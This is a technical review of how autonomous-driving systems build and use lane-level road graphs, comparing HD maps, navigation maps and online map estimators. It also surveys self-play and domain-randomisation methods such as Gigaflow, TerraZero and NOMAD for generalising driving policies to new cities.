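An HD map contains the whole graph, including lanes, links and traffic rules, but someone has to survey the street first. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) describes making and maintaining these maps as costly and slow. Ordinary cars can do some of the surveying. *HD Map Generation from Noisy Multi-Route Vehicle Fleet Data on Highways* (2023) combined sensor data from many motorway drives into a map with an average sideways error of 0.49 metres, including slip roads. It recommends well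 over 18 drives past each point, so a company could map a new motorway fairly quickly, though less accurately than a survey would.

HD maps also go out of date. The KITScenes dataset from *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* has a training set of 91 scenes in which the road layout has changed since it was mapped.

Navigation maps cover far more of the world than HD maps. OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain, records the shape, connections and type of each road, according to *Augmenting Lane Perception and Topology Understanding with Standard Definition Navigation Maps* (2023). But it often lacks lane widths, and it has no slip lanes or kerbs at turns. Because of these gaps, *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations on OpenStreetMap, had to relax its rule against leaving the road. *ControlMap* (2026) compared OpenStreetMap with nuPlan's HD maps and notes that whole road segments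 can also be missing from OpenStreetMap.

| Source | Detail | Coverage | Cost | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD map | Lanes, links and rules, to centimetres | Surveyed streets only | High, for surveys and upkeep | Wrong after roadworks until someone updates it |
| Navigation map | Roads and their connections, few lane details | Most of the world, with gaps | Low | Can miss new or altered roads |
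| Online map estimation | Lane lines and sometimes links | What the sensors can see, usually within 30–50 metres | Training, plus computing in each car | Current, but errors can appear anywhere |

### From camera images to lane lines

*MapLightning*, from October 2026, is a recent example of online map estimation. On nuScenes it works as follows:

1. An image network converts the pictures from six cameras into lists of features, one list for each patch of each picture. It includes the current pictures and those from three earlier moments, half a second apart.
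2. The system adds learned labels to each patch for its camera, time and position in the picture.
3. It combines the patches with 1,200 "map tokens", which are lists of numbers that begin the same for every scene. In four rounds of self-attention, all the patches and tokens exchange information, so that patches along the same kerb can reinforce each other.
4. It discards the patches and keeps the map tokens as a summary of the scene.
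5. A decoder with 50 slots reads the tokens. Each slot can produce one line made of 20 points, and six rounds of adjustment move the points into place. The output is each line's coordinates and its type: lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing.

Older estimators such as MapTRv2 instead project the image features onto a grid seen from above, which requires the exact position and angle of each camera. When the researchers added large errors to the camera positions, MapTRv2's score on nuScenes fell from 26.7 to 7.5. MapLightning doesn't use these measurements, so its score stayed at 35.3. But it learned its labels for one arrangement of cameras, so a car with a different arrangement would probably need a retrained model.

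The table gives mean average precision for MapLightning and MapTracker, an earlier camera-only model, in an area of 60 by 30 metres around the car. The two disjoint splits come from Yuan and colleagues and from Lilja and colleagues, who had found that map scores fall steeply in new places.

| Model and dataset | Original split | Yuan's disjoint split | Lilja's near-extrapolation split |
|---|---|---|---|
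| MapLightning, nuScenes | 77.7 | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| MapTracker, nuScenes | 76.1 | 40.3 | 27.5 |
| MapLightning, Argoverse 2 | 78.0 | 74.1 | 63.3 |
| MapTracker, Argoverse 2 | 76.9 | 71.3 | 52.7 |

On the original splits, MapLightning seems barely better than MapTracker. In new districts its lead grows to about 8 points on nuScenes and 11 on Argoverse 2, so most of the progress was not visible on the original splits. MapLightning's scores on the two disjoint splits of nuScenes differ by 10 points, although both splits have little overlap between training and test areas. The choice of districts probably explains much of that difference. All these tests use cities that also supplied training data, so they don't measure how well MapLightning would work in a new city.

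In new districts of nuScenes, MapLightning scored lowest on lane dividers, at 28.3, compared with 36.7 for road boundaries and 41.0 for crossings. This matters because a road graph needs the lanes as well as the edges of the road.

### Predicting which lanes connect

Turning a set of lane lines into a graph also requires working out how they connect. Lu and Dubbelman (2022), in *Self-Supervised Road Layout Parsing with Graph Auto-Encoding*, trained an early network to find the nodes of a road graph in a top-view image and predict which of them connect. The network learned by reconstructing the image from its own graph, so it needed no labelled connections. The graph represented whole roads rather than individual lanes.

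OpenLane-V2, the usual benchmark today, tests how well models predict lane centrelines and the links between them. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the links as a matrix of the same kind as a road graph's successor matrix. The benchmark also tests how well models predict which traffic lights and signs apply to each lane.

To score the links, the benchmark matches predicted lanes to true ones and ranks each lane's predicted links by confidence. At each correct link, it calculates the share of links up to that point in the ranking that are correct. The lane's score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of true links. Suppose a lane leads to two others, and its ranked links are correct, false and correct. Its score is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If the estimator failed to detect one of those two lanes, the score could not exceed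 0.5, even if its other link predictions were perfect. The benchmark averages the scores over all lanes and reports the result out of 100.

Most methods detect the lanes and then give every pair a confidence score for being linked. TopoNet, for example, proposes 200 lanes per scene, which makes 39,800 possible links. In *Refine Connections, Close the Gap*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) add a graph neural network, TopoEnhance, that corrects these scores. They train it to pick out the real links in a true lane graph after shifting the lanes slightly and adding false lanes. In use, it takes the lanes and scores from another model, computes its own score for each link and averages the two, giving its own a weight of 0.6–0.9.

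On the original Argoverse 2 split, TopoEnhance raised TopoNet's link score from 10.9 to 21.8. Perfect links between the lanes TopoNet had detected would have scored 24.4. On a split with no geographic overlap between training and test data, the score rose from 3.3 to 10.2, and perfect links would have scored 11.5. Most of the remaining loss in new places therefore comes from missing or misplaced lanes, and better reasoning about links can't recover it.

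*TopoMaskV3* (Kalfaoglu, Ozturk and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first disjoint splits designed for OpenLane-V2. The paper's overall score averages two measures of lane detection and the square root of the link score. Its camera model scored 42.5 on the original split and 27.9 in new districts. On three splits with new cities it scored 22.3, 20.7 and 28.3, so new cities were harder than new districts on two of the three. The paper's link scores can't be compared directly with those of Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, because the two papers use different versions of the measure. For TopoNet in new districts, *TopoMaskV3* reports a link score of 12.7, and Wang, Zhuang and colleagues report 3.3.

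Other methods avoid predicting separately whether each pair of lanes connects. *Unified Modeling of Lane and Lane Topology for Driving Scene Reasoning* (2026) predicts connected lanes directly from the image features. *Generative Lane Topology Reasoning via Autoregressive Model with Geometry Prior* (2026) first trains a network on a large collection of maps, so that it learns what lane graphs usually look like. This training could help at a partly hidden junction, but it could also make the network draw a typical junction where the real one is unusual.

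### A navigation map as a hint

An estimator can also use a navigation map of the area, even one without lanes. *NavMapFusion* (Monninger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave a camera-based estimator the road lines from OpenStreetMap and tested it on Yuan's disjoint split of nuScenes.

| Area around the car | Cameras only | With navigation map |
|---|---|---|
| 60 × 30 m | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 80 × 40 m | 20.9 | 21.9 |
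| 100 × 50 m | 22.4 | 26.6 |
| 120 × 60 m | 11.8 | 18.0 |
| 150 × 75 m | 6.1 | 9.6 |

The three larger areas use more lenient distance limits, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The map added nothing close to the car, where the cameras see well, and helped more at longer range. A change in training raised the 100-metre score further, to 27.2. But MapLightning scores 42.1 on the same split and area without a navigation map, so a better camera model raised the score much more than the map did. Whether the map would still help MapLightning is unknown.

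A wrong map can give worse results than no map. When Monninger and colleagues supplied the map of a different street, the score fell from 26.6 to 17.8, compared with 22.4 for cameras alone. Including wrong maps in a tenth of the training examples raised it to 24.0. In one night scene, the estimator missed a road on the left that was absent from OpenStreetMap. They attribute this to over-reliance on the map, but the camera-only version missed the road too.

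Results on lane connections are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Online Road Network Perception and Reasoning with Standard Definition Maps* (Zhang, Paz and colleagues, 2024) reports that navigation maps improved centreline detection by 30%. *SMART* (2025) trains a network to draw lane graphs from navigation maps and satellite images, then passes what the network has learned to an online estimator. Its link score on Argoverse 2 is 37.0, while the best camera-only model in the comparison by Wang, Zhuang and colleagues scores 23.9. That comparison uses the original split, so SMART's lead may not hold on unseen streets.

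*ReSMap*, which uses satellite images, scores 54.9 on Yuan's disjoint split of nuScenes, 9 points above MapLightning. Almost all of its advantage is in crossings (69.5 against 49.6) and road boundaries (58.7 against 51.7). Overhead images seem to help least with lane dividers, where the scores are 36.6 and 36.1. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which uses aerial images, scores 54.7 on a disjoint split, compared with 84.4 on the original one.

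### How one wrong link changes a route

A navigation map normally supplies the route as a list of roads. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) matches each road to the lanes the car has detected, which turns the list into a path through the lane graph. This works only if the graph has the necessary links.

In the earlier T-junction, a car in the right lane (piece 1) takes the right turn (piece 4) into the side street (piece 6). If the estimator misses the link from 1 to 4, the graph contains no path to the side street. The planner has to stop, or drive straight on and look for another way, although the turn is open and both lanes are on the map. A graph policy also loses information, because the queue in the side street no longer affects the value at piece 1. With the same example weights and two rounds of messages, that value falls from 0.7 to 0.2.

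A false link can be more dangerous. Suppose the car is in the left lane (piece 2) and the planner picks the route with the lowest total, counting metres and adding 10 for a lane change. The correct route moves into the right lane and then turns, for a total of 10 + 10 + 9.9 + 18 = 47.9. If the estimator adds a link from 2 to 4, the planner finds a route with a total of 37.9 that turns right from the left lane, across the path of traffic going straight on. The two pieces are only 3 metres apart, and Wang, Zhuang and colleagues accept a lane as correctly detected if it is up to 3 metres off, so a planner might not be able to identify the false link from the geometry.

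Small error rates add up along a route. If each link is correct 95% of the time, independently of the others, a route with five links is fully correct only 77% of the time. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues checked whether predicted graphs contained every link on the car's actual route, typically 70–110 metres long. They counted only routes whose lanes had all been detected.

| Model | Intact routes, original links | Intact routes, with TopoEnhance |
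|---|---|---|
| TopoNet | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| TopoMLP | 94.8% | 100% |
| TopoLogic | 92.4% | 93.7% |
| SMART | 91.4% | 98.8% |

These percentages imply only about 75–80 routes per model, on the original split. The share in new places would probably be lower, since undetected lanes would break many more routes. Predicted links between lanes can also change from one frame to the next, so a planner that rereads the graph every frame could keep changing its route. For lanes that stayed in view, SMART's prediction of whether two of them connect changed in 10.5% of consecutive frame pairs, and TopoEnhance cut this to 6.4%.

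### Measured effects on planning

In the cleanest test of links, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues trained LaneGCN twice on the same detected lanes, once with TopoNet's links and once with the corrected ones. For the self-driving car's own path three seconds ahead, the share of cases in which all six predictions ended more than 2 metres from the car's true position fell from 8.4% to 6.1% with the corrected links. Correcting the links alone therefore improved prediction, but the predicted paths were never driven.

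Better lane lines improve path prediction less than they improve map scores. In *MapLightning*'s comparison, replacing MapTRv2's map with MapLightning's raised the map score from 18.0 to 32.4, but reduced the error at the end of predicted paths only from 0.958 to 0.914 metres. MapTR's map scored lower than MapTRv2's, at 12.2, yet its path error was slightly smaller, at 0.952 metres. This may be because many of the map errors were in places where no vehicle was about to drive.

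Two older studies tested planning itself. When *MP3* (2021) replaced its predicted map and route with the true ones, its planner always followed the route. The paper adds that leaving the route was sometimes an easier way to avoid a collision than changing speed. *Learning and Aggregating Lane Graphs for Urban Automated Driving* (2023) planned routes on predicted graphs and found that many routes on an older method's graphs did not match the true routes, probably because missing links left no path to the goal. The review *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that map scores alone aren't enough to judge whether a map is useful, and calls for tests that include a predictor or planner.

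### Planning with an unreliable map, or without one

An estimator can output an uncertainty estimate for each line. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) explains that this is useful because, if the map shows a sharp turn that doesn't exist, a predictor that treats the map as certain will make a wrong prediction with high confidence. A version of MapLightning estimates an error range for every point. *MapDiffusion* (2025) instead generates several maps of the same scene and measures how much they differ. The differences are largest in areas the cameras can't see.

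The evidence that estimating map uncertainty improves path prediction is mixed. *MapDiffusion* cites earlier work in which it improved prediction by up to 15%, and *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) shows examples where it kept predicted paths on the road. But *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction* (2025) found that earlier uncertainty methods generally made one common predictor, DenseTNT, worse, although its own method brought consistent gains. Estimating uncertainty can also make the map itself less accurate. On the near-extrapolation split of nuScenes, it lowered MapLightning's score by 2.9 points and MapTRv2's by 8.7, whereas earlier research on the original split found almost no loss.

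The planner also needs a reliable probability for each link between lanes, because uncertainty about a line's position doesn't show whether two lanes connect. If the link for the right turn at the T-junction had a probability of 60%, the car could stay in the right lane, slow down and check again from closer range.

A policy can also plan a path directly from camera images, so a missing link in a road graph can't break its route. It still has to work out the road layout, and it can still depend on familiar streets, as DrivoR did on NAVSIMv1. Poh and colleagues found that 83.8% of the validation scenes in the original split overlap with training scenes, so developers who test on that split could easily miss this dependence.

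*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues for explicit links with the example of a junction where right turns are banned and the car's lane leads only straight on. The links and the sign together rule out the turn. The paper claims that planners working from images alone always get this wrong, but it illustrates this strong claim with only one junction. Some companies' cars already drive on public roads without HD maps, but they may still estimate lanes as they go, so their results don't show that a policy can do without a road graph.

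## Training on more varied roads

A policy may drive well in a new town because it has trained on many different roads, and how those roads were represented may matter much less. If so, developers could get most of the expected benefit of a road graph by training an ordinary neural network on more varied roads.

Developers can make training data more varied in several ways. They can record driving in other towns, which adds new roads, while more hours in the same town only add data from the same roads. In a simulator, they can generate new maps, or keep the map and randomly change other settings, such as vehicle size, steering response and traffic-light timing. Randomly changing these settings is called domain randomisation, and it stops the policy from relying on any one setting.

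More data from the same roads did little to improve Codevilla and colleagues' camera-based driving policy in CARLA or the map estimator MapTRv2. MapTRv2 improved more when its training data covered additional districts.

### Generated maps

Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built *MetaDrive*, a simulator that assembles maps from seven kinds of block: straight roads, curves, slip roads, forks, roundabouts, T-junctions and crossroads. The program picks a block, draws its lane count, lane width or curvature at random, and rotates it until one of its open ends fits an open end of the existing map. If the new block would cross an existing road, the program tries another. After too many failures, it removes the previous block and continues from there.

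The policies learned to drive by reinforcement learning. Each received the distance to the nearest obstacle in 240 directions, the vehicle's speed, heading and distance from the road edges, and checkpoints about 50 metres apart along the route. None received a road graph or a list of lanes.

Li and colleagues found that a policy trained on a single map did far worse on unseen maps than on its own. As they added training maps, success on unseen maps rose, and crashes and off-road driving fell, until the policy did about as well on unseen maps as on the training maps. They found this with two learning algorithms and repeated each experiment five times. Enough variety can therefore close the generalisation gap without a road graph, at least when the unseen maps come from the same generator and use the same seven kinds of block.

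However, training on more generated maps did not improve these policies' success on real maps from Waymo's recordings. Replacing generated scenes with real ones did improve it, even with the total kept at 100 training scenes. Road shape may not be the only reason, because vehicles on the generated maps reacted to the policy's car, while those on the real maps replayed their recorded paths.

### Gigaflow: eight maps and many kinds of driver

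Four years later, a policy that trained only on synthetic maps did transfer to real ones. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained it in Gigaflow, the simulator they present in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Gigaflow starts from eight CARLA maps with 136 kilometres of road in total, and stretches, slants and mirrors them to produce 128 variants. Mirroring turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, so the policy had probably practised on both sides of the road.

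Most of the variety came from the vehicles and their drivers. One network controlled every road user, up to 150 at a time, but the simulator gave each a different body and a different reward:

- Lengths ranged from 0.8 to 7 metres, so the same policy practised as anything from a pedestrian to a small lorry.
- The penalty for a collision ranged from almost nothing to three times the value of reaching the goal, which produced both reckless and cautious drivers.
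- Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason.
- Traffic lights had random timings, and a fifth of the training episodes had no working lights.

Each driver received its own settings but not the others', so it had to cope with neighbours whose behaviour it couldn't predict. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost under $8,000.

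Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy zero-shot on three sets of benchmarks:

| Test | Measure | Gigaflow | Best other method compared | Were the maps new to Gigaflow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (val14 scenes) | Closed-loop score | 93.8 | 92.2 | Yes |
| Waymax (Waymo scenes) | Collision rate | 0.43% | 4.59% | Yes |
| CARLA leaderboard 1.0 public routes | Driving score | 93 | 90 | No, it trained on variants of CARLA maps |
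| CARLA Longest6 | Driving score | 92 | 83 | No, for the same reason |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are strong evidence that the policy transfers to real road layouts. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The researchers judged that nine were unavoidable from the start and that other road users caused the rest. In both tests, however, simple formulas controlled the other cars.

The results don't show which part of the training was responsible. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did not report how well a policy did when trained on one map instead of eight, or with ordinary drivers instead of varied ones. Their most striking figure, over 3 million kilometres between incidents, does not help identify the cause, because it comes from Gigaflow's own simulator with every driver set to be careful.

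Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to repeat the approach on a real city's roads in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*. They trained two policies by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with 436 kilometres of lanes, about three times the road length in Gigaflow's base maps. The policies scored only 30 and 29 on the CARLA leaderboard routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

Unfamiliar roads explain only part of this difference. The policies sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns, which Sisask and colleagues suspect were unlike anything in Tartu. The policies also lost points because CARLA defines traffic violations differently. In about 84% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. In the other 16%, the car drove around the red line through the oncoming lane, exploiting a loophole in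 the training reward. The networks were also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on far less driving, 57 and 630 simulated years compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

The Tartu experiment gives direct evidence for one kind of domain randomisation. In training, the simulator multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, so the policy had to adjust its commands to how the car responded. Policies trained without these factors steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

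More self-play cannot replace variety in the other drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) reports that a planner trained with a simple reward almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but this reliability did not carry over to traffic that followed a standard car-following formula. Training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. The paper names Gigaflow's varied rewards as an effective but resource-intensive remedy. Even varied self-play may not produce human-like driving. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise a reward can behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and it uses a model of recorded human driving to keep them closer to human behaviour.

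### TerraZero: five sources of maps

TerraZero, a simulator from the company Applied Intuition, uses maps from real recordings but not the recorded driving. It places vehicles at random, gives them random sizes, rewards and responses to the controls, and hides the destination from 30% of them. It also adds parked and crashed cars, roadworks, jaywalkers, and cars with cautious or assertive drivers, all of which follow fixed rules. The policy learns by self-play without human demonstrations.

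*TerraZero* includes the most direct test of whether the source of the maps matters. The researchers trained five policies with the same method on different maps:

- Waymo's recordings, with about 487,000 training scenes;
- all four nuPlan cities;
- the three American nuPlan cities;
- Las Vegas alone;
- five CARLA towns.

They tested each policy zero-shot on Waymo's scenes and on each of the four nuPlan cities, using about 100 scenes for each combination. They measured realism with the policy driving all the vehicles, and safety with the policy driving one car among replayed traffic. The safety score was the worst of four results: collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and coming too close to a collision.

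Average realism over the five targets ranged only from 0.720 for the CARLA policy to 0.731 for the Waymo policy, and average safety ranged from 0.722 to 0.740. Training on five artificial towns therefore worked almost as well as training on hundreds of thousands of real scenes. The Las Vegas policy also did about as well in the other cities as the policy trained on all four. By contrast, the planner in *Towards learning-based planning* trained on Las Vegas recordings lost more than a third of its closed-loop score elsewhere.

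The most surprising result came from Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The policy trained only on the American cities, where traffic keeps right, had a realism score of 0.747 there, and the policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The Waymo policy scored 0.753. The researchers infer that the policies learned to follow the lanes' direction rather than keep to one side of the road. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues report a contrary finding for policies trained in the source city, so the result may depend on the training method or the measure of success.

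#### How much the small differences mean

The realism score is a coarse measure of driving skill. In the 2023 version of the test, vehicles that never moved scored 0.501 and recorded human drivers scored only 0.722. In the 2024 version, ordinary self-play scored 0.710 and the best imitation model scored 0.766, so the methods in that comparison differed by at most 0.056.

On this scale, one result in the transfer study looks less reassuring. On Waymo's scenes, the Waymo policy scored 0.745 and the nuPlan policy 0.713, a difference of 0.032 that does not show in the averages. A larger test on the standard set of Waymo scenes suggests that much of this difference was due to chance or the shortened procedure. In that test, a Waymo policy scored 0.740 and a nuPlan policy 0.733, with collision rates of 0.6% and 0.7%, after both had trained for longer than the policies in the transfer study.

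The safety test is also too small to detect modest losses. If each scene were a pass or a fail, a score of 0.83 over 100 scenes would have a standard error of about 0.04, more than twice the spread between the sources. Another problem is that the replayed traffic could not react to the policy.

Scores varied far more with where a policy was tested than with where it was trained. Average safety was 0.544 in Las Vegas and 0.82–0.83 in the other nuPlan cities, and the policy trained only in Las Vegas had no advantage there. Boston had the lowest realism, which the researchers attribute largely to faulty road edges in the converted maps. A developer who compared only the Las Vegas policy's safety scores in Las Vegas and Boston would conclude that it drove better in a new city.

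The researchers credit domain randomisation for the transfer, but all five policies were trained with it. A fair test would repeat the study with fixed vehicles, rewards and traffic. The results weaken the claim that a policy needs many different real roads, since the CARLA policy trained on so few. They fit better with the idea that varied traffic and vehicles matter most once the policy has trained on the usual types of junction.

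Training on unusual events seems to help policies handle those events. On InterPlan, which adds roadworks, accidents and jaywalkers to nuPlan scenes, TerraZero's main policy scored 70.9. The best earlier method scored 63.7, and a policy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored 42.1. However, TerraZero's training included scripted versions of the same kinds of event, so InterPlan tested it on new examples of familiar types of event. Its training maps also came from nuPlan, as InterPlan's do.

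### Choosing which scenes to practise

A driving policy learns little from random scenes that are too easy or impossible. In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) choose scenes based on the policy's progress. They represent each CARLA junction as a graph whose nodes lie at regular intervals along the lanes. A node can hold the policy's car, another vehicle, an obstacle or nothing. The links between nodes show which destinations each vehicle can reach. One program fills graphs at random, and another makes small changes to scenes that have proved useful, such as adding a car.

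To decide which scenes are useful, the method compares the network's forecast of its future reward, V, with what happens. At each step t, with reward r and situation s, the error in the forecast is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Suppose the network forecasts 2 points as the car enters a junction, and after one step without reward it forecasts 5. The error is 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 2 = 2.95, so the drive is going better than expected. A scene's usefulness is

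U = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0),

where k runs from t to the end of the drive, T is the number of steps and λ = 0.9 gives less weight to later errors. An easy scene scores near zero because the network correctly forecasts success. A hopeless one also scores near zero because the network correctly forecasts failure.

The researchers trained three camera policies for the same number of steps and tested them at junctions excluded from training. A density of 1.0 means the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles the scene allows.

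| Traffic density | Fixed scenes | Random scenes | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% |

Random scenes more than doubled the success rate in the densest traffic, and the curriculum added another 21 percentage points. Part of the curriculum's advantage may be faster learning, since its lead over random scenes there was larger halfway through training, at 38 points.

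Variety probably helped these policies deal with other vehicles more than with new road shapes. Nearly every failure was a collision, and even the policy trained on fixed scenes left the road in at most 2% of drives. The policies chose only a speed and a sideways distance from the centre of the lane, so the lane determined most of the steering. Abouelazm and colleagues give no success rates for the training junctions, so the generalisation gap is unknown.

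### Variety in recorded data

Recordings are harder to vary than simulations, because a car has to drive in each new place. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, asks whether adding new places helps more than adding extra recordings. The model receives the positions and movements of up to 21 road users for 30 moments and predicts a summary of the next 20. A second network computes the actual summary from those 20 moments. Each summary is a list of 512 numbers, and the "surprise" is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual lists.

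Jaiswal tested every version on 24,988 validation scenes from Argoverse 2:

| Training data | Scenes | Surprise | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| nuPlan and Argoverse 2 | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

At equal size, mixing the datasets lowered surprise by 16.5%. But about three-quarters of the mixed pool came from Argoverse 2, which was also used for the test, so the improvement may come from familiarity with it. The comparison with 200,000 Argoverse 2 scenes avoids this problem, but it relies on a single run that became unstable, and Jaiswal advises caution. The label "one geography" is also misleading, since nuPlan alone covers several cities on two continents.

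The study can't show whether varied roads help driving, because the model controls no car and receives no information about the road. Each version also learns its own summaries, so a version whose summaries vary less from scene to scene could have lower surprise without predicting traffic any better. Feng and colleagues found that Waymo's data transferred best when the datasets were the same size. This is better evidence that varied recordings help, because they measured errors in metres. Wayve, a British self-driving company, also trains on varied recordings from fleets of cars.

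### Variety and lane input together

Representation may still matter despite the self-play results, because the policies already receive the road in a convenient form. TerraZero's policy reads up to 200 nearby road segments. Seven numbers describe each one: its position relative to the car (two numbers), its length and width, its direction (two numbers) and its type, which is lane, painted line or road edge. A left-hand bend in Singapore therefore has the same format as one in a CARLA town. The input leaves out buildings, road surfaces and signs, which caused trouble for camera policies in Town 2.

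TerraZero's policy receives its segments as an unordered set, without links to their successors or neighbours. The simulator uses the lane graph to choose reachable destinations during training, but the policy never receives it. If the policy transfers as well as the scores suggest, it can infer enough about how lanes connect from the positions and directions of the segments.

Gigaflow's policy gets more information from the graph. It also reads unordered points, but each lane point includes its road distance to the next goal, which a shortest-path algorithm computes in advance. At the earlier T-junction, if the goal were in the side street, points on the right turn would have a short distance and points straight ahead would have a much longer one or none. The policy can therefore choose the turn without working out which pieces connect. TerraZero's policy gets only the goal's relative position,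 yet it scored 94.2 on the nuPlan scenes where Gigaflow scored 93.8, although TerraZero, unlike Gigaflow, had trained on nuPlan's maps.

Some evidence suggests that representation and variety can partly replace each other. GoRela, which uses relative coordinates, learned to predict traffic from far fewer examples than older networks needed. Conversely, extra training on bent roads made up for some of what LaneGCN could not learn from its links. Researchers could measure the trade-off by repeating the proposed comparison of true and shuffled links with 1, 10 and 100 training maps. Variety can replace true links if their advantage shrinks towards zero as the number of maps grows, but developers should use both if the advantage stays the same.

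Both simulators also give the car exact or nearly exact knowledge of its surroundings. Gigaflow adds some noise and hides part of the map during training, but neither policy has to find a lane in a camera image. *TerraZero* also requires maps with complete lane connections for both training and testing. One way to handle camera images is to train on lists and then transfer the skill to a camera network, as Rowe and colleagues do. According to *SHRED* (2026), a system called TerraTransfer does something similar by aligning a self-play policy with a vision network already trained on images. The camera network then has to recognise lanes in unfamiliar streets, so it needs varied images as well as varied roads.

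## Adapting a policy to a new city

An operator entering a new city can use its existing policy unchanged, which is called zero-shot transfer, or first change the policy using information from that city, which is called adaptation. A high score after adaptation shows that a method can prepare a policy for a particular city. It is weak evidence of how the policy would perform on unseen roads, because adaptation may have included the test streets.

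Adaptation methods differ most in what they need from the new city. Some need nothing and only improve the policy's original training. Others need a lane map, the written traffic rules, or recordings that don't include the human driver's path. The most expensive methods need human demonstrations. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues describe this as the usual practice, in which a company records human driving in the new city and trains its policy further on the recordings.

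### Reusing what the planner already has

*To Route or to Adapt?* (October 2026) tests how well a planner can drive in a new area without new data. The planner has a shared part and four "experts", each a small set of extra weights for one training area. The researchers tested it on three new maps in Japan: a research campus, a suburban district and an open park.

The score for each eight-second plan was its lateral offset, the farthest it strays sideways from the line of the lane the car starts in. A lower offset is meant to be better, but the measure is crude because a correct right turn has a large offset and a car that never moves has none.

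Using the expert from the nearest training area gave an average offset of 13.7 metres. None of eight methods for choosing an expert scene by scene improved on this. Even choosing the best expert with hindsight would have lowered the average by only 0.9 metres, so the existing experts contained little that could help on these maps.

Distorting the old training roads helped more in the least familiar place. The researchers rotated lanes by up to 45°, bent their centre lines by up to 3 metres and deleted some lane boundaries, then trained the shared part on these distorted roads. Combining this shared part with one of the experts lowered the offset in the open park from 31.9 to 11.1 metres, but raised it on the other two maps from under 5 metres to about 8. The method is meant for unfamiliar inputs and could harm driving in every original area, because all four experts depend on the shared part.

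### NOMAD: practice on the new city's map

NOMAD, which Wang, Rahmani and colleagues released in February 2026 and later revised, needs a map of the new city but no human driving there. In the main experiment, it adapts a Boston policy to Singapore as follows:

1. Behaviour cloning trains a policy on 3,200 recorded Boston scenes.
2. A program reads the lanes and the links between them from Singapore's map. It draws a traffic density at random, places cars along the lanes and gives each a speed near the local limit. It then follows the lane links to choose a destination that the car can reach. A car travelling at 10 metres per second typically gets one about 90 metres ahead. With eight scenes for each of 3,200 map segments, this produces 25,600 scenes.
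3. Copies of the cloned policy drive all the vehicles in these scenes and improve by self-play. The reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and a penalty discourages the policy from departing from the Boston clone.
4. The developers save many versions during training and choose one according to how they value success against human-like driving.

The policy receives a list of road pieces without the links between them, but the road graph is still useful here because the program that builds the policy's practice scenes uses those links.

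NOMAD also needs rough estimates of the new city's traffic density and speed limits. The researchers estimated Singapore's traffic density from vehicle counts in recordings. Their map data had no speed limits, so they used the fastest starting speed recorded in each map segment. A company could get traffic density and speed limits from public sources. Moderate errors in the density estimate had almost no effect on success, but large ones clearly lowered it.

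#### The training objective

Training looks for the policy π_θ that maximises

J(θ) = J_PPO(θ) − λ E[(1/H) Σₜ D(π⁰(·|oₜ) ‖ π_θ(·|oₜ))].

The first term comes from PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning:

J_PPO(θ) = E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) A)].

Here A measures how much better an action turned out than expected, and ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability before the update. The term rises when good actions become more likely. The "clip" function replaces any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearer limit, so raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in a single update doesn't increase the term any further.

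The second term is the penalty. π⁰ is the Boston clone, oₜ is what a car observes at step t, H is the number of steps in the scene and λ is 0.08. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln(P(a)/Q(a)),

where the sum runs over all actions a.

Suppose the clone goes straight with a probability of 90% and steers left with a probability of 10%. If the new policy gives each action 50%, D is 0.37. If it cuts the probability of going straight to 1%, D is 3.82. The penalty is therefore largest when the new policy almost never takes an action that the clone takes often. The policy can still avoid such an action where the reward for doing so is large enough, for example where the behaviour learned in Boston would take the car off the road.

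#### Results in Singapore

The table shows results on 800 Singapore scenes that were not used for practice. Realism is the Waymo sim-agent score.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Boston clone | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Singapore clone | 55.5% | 0.701 |
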